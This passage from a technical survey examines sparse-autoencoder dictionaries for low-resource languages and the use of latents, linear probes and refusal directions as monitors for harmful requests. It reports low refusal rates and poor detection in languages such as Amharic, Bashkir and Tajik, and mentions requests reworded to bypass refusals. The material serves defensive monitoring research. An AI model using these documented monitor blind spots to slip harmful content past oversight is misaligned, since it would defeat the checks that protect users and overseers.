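Another remedy is to train the dictionary on the same mix of data as the model. Outsiders usually can't, because developers seldom publish that mix, but text generated by the model approximates it. Cho and colleagues prompted models with only the start-of-text token and trained dictionaries on what the models wrote. For Llama-3.1-8B, they generated about 180 million tokens, covering 98% of the model's vocabulary.

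For larger models, dictionaries trained on this text were no more consistent across seeds than those trained on ordinary web text. In five of seven models, the dictionaries trained on this text had a smaller share of latents that fired often on random strings of tokens, a sign that fewer latents reflected quirks of the training data. Cho and colleagues did not test languages separately.

Matching the model's mixture also keeps its rare languages rare in the dictionary's training data. If Swahili made up 0.01% of the generated text, 180 million tokens would include about 18,000 of Swahili, and a concept that appears once in 10,000 Swahili tokens would come up about twice. Karne's Serbian misses occurred in Gemma Scope 2, which has such a matched mixture. A matched mixture is a sensible default for reconstructing typical text, but it doesn't give rare languages extra weight.

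### Costs and evidence

Andrylie and colleagues suggest training on equal amounts of text in many languages so that dictionaries learn language-specific concepts more evenly. They didn't train such a dictionary, and the balanced Tiny Aya dictionaries have no English-heavy counterpart to compare them with. The only direct evidence comes from the matched Wikipedia dictionaries, and it is weak. Training on an even mixture takes no more computation than training on English alone, but it leaves fewer tokens for English and code.

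Widening the dictionary is meant to capture rarer features without changing the training mixture. In the earlier worked example, the Swahili concept needed about 100 million live latents under the English-heavy mixture. By Gao and colleagues' trend, going from 1 million to 100 million latents would take about 20 times as many tokens. If the computation per token also rises in proportion to the number of latents, training the dictionary itself would take about 2,000 times as much computation. For a single low-resource language, widening the dictionary would therefore take far more computation than the other remedies.

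| Remedy | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced mixture | Less text in English and code | Small gains in steering on Gemma, mixed on Llama |
| The model's own mixture | Access to the data, or generating a substitute | Doesn't correct a shortage of rare languages |
| Wider dictionary | Much more computation and text | Rarer concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet; no test on a low-resource language |
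| Small extra dictionary | Probably 200 million or more tokens per language | Large reconstruction gains in seven languages, with English unharmed |
| Fine-tuning on one domain | Can damage other text | Best reconstruction of Russian; better coverage of physics vocabulary |

For a language with a few hundred million tokens of available text, the extra dictionary looks like the best first choice. For a language with less text, training a new multilingual dictionary on a mix that includes all of it is probably safer, because the dictionary can use text in the other languages to learn any concepts that the model represents the same way in every language. Neither option helps if the model has not learned the language.

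### An experiment that would measure coverage

None of these results directly measures concept coverage. Steering, like Deng and colleagues' score, relies on averages over thousands of tokens, which a latent for a rare idiom hardly affects. A dictionary could work perfectly for steering a model into Swahili and still have no latent for any Swahili idiom. Explained variance is more informative, but common words dominate it.

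A direct experiment would keep one model and one layer fixed and train dictionaries on an English-only mixture, an English-heavy one and a balanced one. Each mixture would need at least three seeds, and all the dictionaries would have the same width, L0 and number of training tokens. At the three hours per dictionary reported for the Wikipedia runs, the nine dictionaries would take 27 hours on one H100. Training each on 2.1 billion tokens would bring the total to about 460 hours, if training time grows in proportion to the number of tokens.

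Native speakers would then list concepts for each language, some shared by all the languages and some found in only one, and collect sentences with and without each concept. The sentences without the concept should be in the same language and on similar topics, so that a latent for Swahili in general isn't mistaken for a latent for a Swahili proverb. The researcher would exclude any concept that a linear probe can't detect in the raw activations.

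For each remaining concept, the researcher would choose the best latent using half the sentences and measure its miss rate on the other half. The cutoff would be set to give every dictionary the same false-alarm rate. For concepts common to all languages, choosing the latent from English sentences and testing it on Swahili ones would also be useful, because people often use dictionaries this way. The test should check every token, not only the last one.

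A concept would count as covered if its miss rate fell below a limit fixed in advance, such as 20%. With 200 Swahili concepts and coverage near 40%, the standard error from sampling concepts alone is about 3.5 points. If English-only dictionaries trained with different seeds covered 36%, 40% and 44%, a single balanced dictionary at 45% would be weak evidence of an improvement, but three balanced ones between 55% and 60% would be convincing. The same test on English and code concepts would show what the extra languages had displaced.

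## Detecting harmful text in low-resource languages

Language models refuse harmful requests less reliably in low-resource languages than in English, so a second check is more useful there. A sparse dictionary could provide one. If a latent fires on threats, a monitor can flag any text that activates it, whether or not the model refuses. But the monitor relies on the same model's activations, so it may miss threats in languages the model understands poorly.

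A missed threat can result from any of the four failures set out earlier: the model lacks the feature, no latent matches it, a matching latent does not fire, or the person running the monitor overlooks the firing. Researchers seldom establish which of these happened, though an experiment's design often rules some out.

### Refusal rates by language

*LSR* (2026), a benchmark that gives models matched harmful requests in English and four West African languages, reports refusal rates of about 90% in English and 35% to 55% in the others. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, cite a study of 23 languages by Aziz and co-workers in which refusal fell from 87.9% to 43.9% in low-resource languages. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, found that Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, failed to refuse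 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 61.5% in Yoruba, 87.9% in Bashkir (a Turkic language spoken in Russia) and 92.0% in Tajik.

Ivanova's figures count every answer that isn't a refusal, including confused ones, so they probably overstate the harm. Counting only harmful answers has the opposite problem, because a model can fail to answer without refusing. In tests of models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) found harmful answers less often in four lower-resource languages (52.7% on average) than in English (64.3%). In those four languages, the models deflected requests because of their language or failed to produce a usable answer more often, but did not refuse more often. Genuine refusals made up 70.1% of the non-harmful answers in English but only 23.3% to 60.8% in six other languages.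 In larger open models and in commercial ones, refusals were the largest category in every language.

*AfriGuard* (2026) gives a similar warning about African languages, where a model's poor writing can look like a refusal. These complications matter less for a monitor that reads the request, because the request is equally harmful however the model responds.

### Toxicity classifiers in five languages

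Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, tested whether a toxicity detector built on latents carries over from one language to another. They used the Gemma Scope dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B and its instruction-tuned version. For each text, they summed each latent's activation over all the tokens and recorded a 1 if the total exceeded 1, and a 0 otherwise. They then trained a logistic regression, a linear classifier, to predict from these values whether a text was toxic.

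The classifier was trained on the language it would be tested on, on English only, or with translation into English. The table gives F1 scores for the base model, then the instruction-tuned one. The last column gives the Jaccard overlap between the 20 most influential latents in each language and the top 20 in English.

| Test language | Trained on the same language | Trained on English | With translation into English | Overlap with English latents |
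|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.969 / 0.969 | – | – | – |
| Russian | 0.973 / 0.973 | 0.888 / 0.903 | 0.886 / 0.903 | 0.237 / 0.263 |
| German | 0.945 / 0.941 | 0.710 / 0.722 | 0.708 / 0.723 | 0.098 / 0.093 |
| Spanish | 0.926 / 0.928 | 0.768 / 0.792 | 0.771 / 0.790 | 0.212 / 0.207 |
| Chinese | 0.856 / 0.858 | 0.592 / 0.599 | 0.593 / 0.602 | 0.061 / 0.086 |

The paper's text lists French, but the results are for German. The text also describes the loss from English training as 15–20%, whereas the base model's scores fell by 0.085 in Russian and 0.264 in Chinese. If these are macro F1 scores (averages over the toxic and clean classes), like others in the paper, random guessing would score about 0.5 on balanced data, and the English-trained classifier was not much better than that on Chinese.

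The classifiers trained on the test language did well, so Gemma 2 represents toxicity in all five languages, and the dictionaries preserve enough of that information to detect it. This is good evidence that a dictionary trained on mostly English text can cover common kinds of toxicity in other well-resourced languages. Missing toxicity information therefore doesn't explain the transfer losses. An English-trained classifier gives weight to the latents that matter on English examples, and only about 2 of the top 20 Chinese latents are also in the English top 20, compared with about 8 for Russian. The scores are not enough to determine whether the English latents fail to activate on toxic Chinese text or activate but have the wrong weights in the classifier.

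The translation results suggest a third explanation. If the Chinese test texts were translated into English, the dictionary did not have to handle Chinese, yet the score stayed at 0.59. Much of the loss may then come from differences between the datasets, such as what annotators in each language counted as toxic, or from insults that lose their force in translation. Dataset differences would also explain why German did worse than Russian, although German is much closer to English. This reading is tentative because the paper describes the translation condition inconsistently, in one place as testing on translated text and in another as training on it.

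None of the five languages is low-resource, and Gallifant and colleagues leave low-resource languages to further research. A model trained on billions of Chinese sentences has had far more chance to learn to recognize insults in Chinese than in Amharic or Yoruba.

### Latents compared with linear probes

Gallifant and colleagues also compared latents with a linear probe on the raw activations. The toxicity results averaged over languages are nearly tied, although they conclude that latents do better. At layer 20, the middle layer tested, the latents scored 0.794 and the probe 0.792 on the base model, and 0.784 and 0.770 on the instruction-tuned one. At layer 9 of the base model, the probe led by 0.772 to 0.759. Across all layers and both models, neither method led by more than about 0.014.

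The comparison also favoured the latents, because the classifier summed latents over every token while the probe used only the last token. A probe that used every token might have outperformed the classifier. Using only the 10 to 50 latents that differed most between toxic and clean text gave scores of about 0.72 to 0.77, so limiting the classifier to an easily inspected list of latents reduces accuracy somewhat.

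Earlier evidence was mixed on whether latents outperform probes. Gallifant and colleagues cite work in which latents did better when the training data were noisy or limited, including a 2024 Anthropic report by Bricken and co-workers, *Using dictionary learning features as classifiers*. They also cite studies that found no such advantage. If the dictionary keeps most of the relevant information, the two methods should perform about equally well at detecting toxicity in well-resourced languages. Comparing them would tell us more in a low-resource language, where it could show whether poor detection comes from the dictionary or the model.

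### Toxic latents in thirteen languages

*Qwen-Scope* includes a test with fewer moving parts, and two of its 13 languages, Amharic and Tatar, have little text online. The Qwen Team had 5,000 texts per language, half of them toxic. They used 4,000 of these to choose latents and 1,000 to test them. They scored each latent f by how much more often it fired on toxic texts than on clean ones:

Δ_f = P(f fires on a toxic text) − P(f fires on a clean text)

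Each latent's score is the share of toxic texts it fires on minus the share of clean texts it fires on, so a latent that fires on 60% of toxic texts and 4% of clean ones scores 0.56. The method keeps the one to ten highest-scoring latents and flags a text if any of them fires on any token, without training a classifier. On English, this rule reached an F1 above 0.90 with dictionaries for models of 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, compared with 0.67 for flagging every text.

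Latents chosen separately for each language overlapped most between European languages and in the middle layers. Applying the English latents to the other languages without choosing new ones gave uneven results, with weak ones in Amharic. The published scores somewhat overstate performance because they use the best layer for each language, picked on the test texts.

If latents chosen on Amharic text work well in Amharic, the dictionary has the latents a detector needs, and the mistake was choosing them with English examples. If they also fail, either the model represents toxic Amharic too weakly or the dictionary lacks latents for it. A probe on the raw activations would be the next test to help distinguish these explanations.

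### Refusal directions and the separation of harmful requests

Another line of work leaves dictionaries out and looks at where harmful and harmless requests lie in the raw activations. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated harmful and harmless requests from English into 13 other languages and ran them through several open models. For each language they computed a refusal direction, which is the difference between two averages:

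r = (mean activation on harmful requests) − (mean activation on harmless requests)

The activations came from the tokens that close the user's message, just before the model starts to answer. The directions for different languages had consistently high cosine similarity. This suggests that a single latent learned from English could match all of them.

But the two groups of requests were less distinct outside English. Wang and colleagues measured this with the silhouette score. For each activation, let a be its average distance to the others in its own group and b its average distance to the other group. Its score is (b − a) / max(a, b), and these scores are averaged. The average is close to 1 when the groups are tight and far apart, and about 0 when they overlap completely. If an activation lies on average 4 units from the others in its own group and 5 from the other group, its score is (5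 − 4)/5 = 0.2.

The table adds the scores Ivanova published in October 2026 for a larger Qwen model. A dash means the study did not report the language.

| Language | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5-14B (Ivanova) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| German | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.29 | – |
| Chinese | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.28 | – |
| Thai | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.28 | – |
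| Yoruba | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Belarusian | – | – | – | 0.17 |
| Tajik | – | – | – | 0.07 |
| Bashkir | – | – | – | 0.05 |

Poor separation of harmful from harmless requests can't fully explain weak refusal. Llama-3.1-8B had a higher silhouette score on Yoruba than on German, yet it failed to refuse 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba and only 3.5% in German. Wang and colleagues suggest that the harmful Yoruba requests form a compact group that isn't well separated from the harmless ones. The silhouette score also uses the whole activation, most of which has nothing to do with harm.

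Ivanova found that the refusal directions were less universal in languages with very little text. Only the Belarusian direction lined up with the English one. At layer 30, where the English direction was taken, the Bashkir direction was almost at right angles to it (cosine about −0.01). The Bashkir direction aligned best with English in layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik one around layers 20 to 25. Directions from English or Belarusian text also affected refusal in the other languages, though the Belarusian one had only a weak effect in Bashkir. Directions from Bashkir and Tajik text had no reliable effect even in their own languages. This makes sense if the model barely distinguishes harmful Bashkir requests from harmless ones, because the difference between two nearly equal averages is mostly noise.

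The study covers one model and three new languages, and it uses machine-translated requests. Ivanova checked the translations using knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi, and was least confident about Bashkir. A badly translated threat may no longer read as a threat, which would lower the silhouette score without any fault in the model.

A detector can use a direction shared across languages and still separate harmful from harmless text poorly in some of them. Suppose a monitor scores each message by its position along the refusal direction. In English, harmless messages score 0 on average and harmful ones 6, each with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 3 misses about 0.1% of harmful messages and flags about 0.1% of harmless ones. In another language, the direction and spread are the same and harmless messages still average 0, but harmful ones average only 2. The same threshold now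 misses 84% of them. Lowering it to 1 cuts the misses to 16% but also flags 16% of harmless messages. Adjusting the threshold corrects the errors that came from calibrating on English, but it can't remove the rest because the two groups' scores overlap.

If a language model's raw activations don't separate harmful from harmless text well, changing the dictionary's training text can't fix the problem, because each latent's score is calculated from those activations. Reading a different layer or token might help. Balani and Panda cite work by Doda in which probes on the final token missed safety-relevant information present at earlier tokens. Otherwise, the language model needs to be trained on more text in that language.

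### Probes tested on look-alike requests

Results on separating harmful from harmless requests depend heavily on which harmless requests researchers use. Balani and Panda trained linear probes on English activations and tested them on machine translations into nine other languages. The easy version used everyday instructions, unlike the harmful requests, as its harmless examples. The hard version took both kinds from XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe requests with similar wording. For example, a question about how to kill weeds is harmless but shares a verb with a threat. Request length alone partly separated the two kinds in the easy version (a score of 0.69) but barely did so in the hard one (0.53).

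These scores are AUROC values. AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen harmful request above a randomly chosen harmless one, so a detector that guesses at random would score about 0.5.

| Language | Qwen2.5-7B, easy | Qwen2.5-7B, hard | Aya Expanse 8B, easy | Aya Expanse 8B, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.989 | 0.995 |
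| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.999 | 0.980 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.977 | 0.804 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.983 | 0.767 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.912 | 0.547 |

The English probes look almost perfect in every language on the easy set, but on the hard set they lose much of their accuracy in Telugu and Swahili and are close to chance in Amharic. Bad translation is a possible cause, particularly for Amharic, so the researchers translated the requests back into English and measured how closely they matched the originals. The Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese requests matched about equally well, but AUROC fell by 0.208 in Telugu, compared with 0.039 in Arabic and 0.019 in Vietnamese. The number of tokens per word explained roughly half of the link between a language's resources and its drop in AUROC, and with only nine languages, the remaining effect was no longer statistically significant.

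Balani and Panda conclude that the representation of harm itself degrades in low-resource languages. Their experiment doesn't quite establish this, since they never trained a probe on the target language. Swahili activations could contain a clear harm signal in a direction that the English probe doesn't use. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) trained a separate probe for each of 18 languages. The probes detected harm in most of the languages, but those for Yoruba and Zulu performed close to chance in the late layers. For those two languages, the failure is more likely in the model than in the probe.

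Aziz and co-workers had drawn a more hopeful conclusion using easy negatives. They reported that the harm signal is still present in low-resource languages and that resetting the decision threshold on a few examples from the target language restores much of the lost refusal. The two studies are compatible if the signal is present but weak, because a small shift in the threshold can recover many refusals even if the model separates difficult cases poorly. Tests of a latent on harmful text should therefore include harmless sentences in the same language that use the same violent words, since a latent that responds only to those words would pass an easier test.

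### Refusal latents in African languages and in Japanese

*Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages* (Faruna, August 2026) reports that Llama-3-8B refused 90% of harmful requests in Arabic, 46% in Swahili, 30% in Igbo, 22% in Hausa, 16% in Igala and 14% in Yoruba. Faruna also measured the cosine distance (1 minus cosine similarity) between the model's average activation on harmful requests in each language and its average in English. This distance doesn't correspond closely to refusal rates. It was 0.90 in Arabic, where the model refused most often, and 0.41 in Igbo. The measure doesn't subtract the activations on harmless requests, so it probably reflects general differences between languages as well as differences in how the model represents harm.

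Faruna then searched EleutherAI's dictionary for the model's layer 12 and picked the latent that best distinguished harmful English requests from harmless ones. That latent never fired on the harmless requests. Strengthening its direction in the model's activations raised refusals of harmful requests by 70 percentage points in Igbo, 62 in Igala, 53 in Hausa, 20 in Swahili and 6 in Yoruba. In Arabic, refusals fell by 48 points. A direction averaged from English examples raised refusals by about 80 points in the four West African languages, but it also made the model refuse nearly every harmless request.

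These gains are upper bounds. When one person checked 128 outputs by hand, most of the apparent refusals in the smaller models were statements that the model was unsure of the language. Faruna also didn't count how many harmless requests the model refused with the single latent. Faruna argues that these refusals must have been rare because the model's predictions on harmless requests changed by less than a set amount, but the change exceeded that amount for Igbo and Igala at the settings reported above.

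The results suggest that the model can use a direction learned in one language to refuse in others. They are weaker evidence about detection, because Faruna imposed the direction on the model and didn't report how often the latent fires by itself on harmful Igbo text. The latent may fail to fire on such text, or the model may not represent the harm at all. The Arabic result is hard to interpret. Faruna reports that Qwen2.5-7B refused only 11% of harmful Arabic requests, while Wang and colleagues' figures imply about 84% for the instruction-tuned version of that model. The prompts and possibly the model versions differ, so at least one of these baselines may not be typical.

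An informal report on an online forum gives a single example of a latent whose meaning changes between languages. The experiment used 200 requests, each in a plain version and one reworded to get past refusals, and ran them through the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B in English, Japanese, Dutch and Spanish. One latent in a 16,384-latent dictionary fired more strongly in English when the model refused (a coefficient of +0.98), but in Japanese it fired more strongly when the model did not refuse (−0.79).

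That is weak evidence. The English p-value was 0.014, and if the author tested every latent in the dictionary, about 230 would reach that level by chance. We would expect a latent that stood out by luck in English to behave differently in Japanese. Another commenter pointed out that the author kept only 30 tokens of each answer, and a Japanese refusal may open with a long polite phrase, so the automatic judge could have labelled some refusals as compliance. If the result is real, the latent did fire, but anyone who assumed that its English meaning carried over would have interpreted it as the opposite of what it meant.

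### Relying on shared latents

A monitor that uses a latent shared across languages can work in a language for which nobody has collected examples of harmful text. Igala, for example, may have no labelled threats. A person can also see which latent triggered an alarm and on which token, which is difficult with an ordinary classifier.

Several results support using the same latents to detect harmful text across languages. Classifiers trained on English kept most of their accuracy in Russian. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) identified latents associated with harmful answers on one dataset and suppressed them on another, which reduced the share of harmful answers by 6.8 to 7.2 percentage points in each of four languages. Such similar reductions would be surprising if the latents worked mainly in English. Wang and colleagues' finding that refusal directions are parallel across languages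 is further support, at least for languages in which the model usually refuses.

The evidence that languages share features is weakest in languages such as Amharic, Bashkir and Tajik, where a monitor is most needed, and strongest in Russian, German and other languages with large collections of text. Some harmful terms are also specific to one language, so a general latent for insults may respond to translated English abuse but miss a slur or coded political term that exists only in Swahili. Most of the multilingual tests above use translated requests, which leave those terms out.

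A latent that fails to activate on a harmful message also gives the same reading as it would on a safe one. If a monitor rarely flags Tajik messages, it could be because few of them are harmful or because the monitor doesn't work in Tajik.

The choice of detector depends mostly on whether someone can collect labelled examples in the target language. Gallifant and colleagues found that training on the target language beat English transfer, even with only a tenth of the training data. With a few hundred labelled messages, a classifier trained on latents or raw activations in that language is probably better than English transfer. Other options include small specialised classifiers that don't use the language model's activations. *AfriGuard* trained some for African languages, though they still did better on English. Without labelled messages, shared latents can serve as a first filter, provided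 that nobody assumes a text is harmless because the latents don't activate on it.

### An alarm threshold set on English

At the deepest layer Karne tested, latents failed to fire on about 7% of reworded English sentences and 30% of Serbian ones. Suppose a latent for threats has the same miss rates, and a monitor flags a message when the latent's strength exceeds an alarm level. The share of threats that it flags, known as recall, is

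recall = (1 − miss rate) × (share of firings above the alarm level)

Suppose that when the latent fires on English threats, its strength is spread evenly between 2 and 12. The developer sets the alarm at 4 because too many weaker firings come from harmless messages. Eight in ten of these firings exceed 4, so English recall is 0.93 × 0.8, or about 74%. If the latent fires as strongly on Serbian threats, Serbian recall is 0.70 × 0.8, or 56%.

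The firings may also be weaker. Sin and colleagues found that latents fired 20% to 26% less strongly on average in several lower-resource languages, though that average includes texts on which they didn't fire. If Serbian firings are 20% weaker, they range from 1.6 to 9.6, and only 70% of them exceed 4. Recall then falls to 49%, so the monitor misses about 510 of every 1,000 Serbian threats, compared with 256 in English.

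| Alarm level | English recall | Serbian recall, firings equally strong | Serbian recall, firings 20% weaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any firing | 93% | 70% | 70% |
| 2.5 | 88% | 67% | 62% |
| 4 | 74% | 56% | 49% |
| 6 | 56% | 42% | 32% |

Lowering the Serbian alarm threshold from 4 to 3.2 would offset the latent's weaker firing and bring recall back to 56%. Counting every firing would raise recall to 70%, the most any alarm threshold could reach, because the latent stays at zero on the other 30% of threats. That is still below the 74% recall in English at the original threshold. Catching the remaining threats would require adding another detector or, if their scores fall just below the latent's own firing threshold, lowering that threshold.

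A detector can combine several latents, as in the Qwen Team's rule. If three latents each missed 30% of threats independently, all three would miss a given threat only 2.7% of the time. In practice, they are likely to miss the same threats, because a sentence that the model represents poorly may activate none of them. Combining latents can also raise the false alarm rate, since three latents that each fire on 1% of harmless messages could together flag up to 3%.

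The 30% figure is a rough guide, because Karne checked only the last token of each sentence and included latents for all kinds of content, not just harmful content.

If few of the threats are in Serbian, overall recall won't reveal the problem, but a test on the target language needs few examples. With 100 Serbian threats and a true recall of 49%, the standard error is about 5 points, which is small enough to distinguish that recall from the 74% in English. The test also needs harmless Serbian messages that sound threatening, because a lower alarm level will flag more of them. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that an alarm level set on one dataset didn't carry over to another, and that probes for harmful requests flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful.
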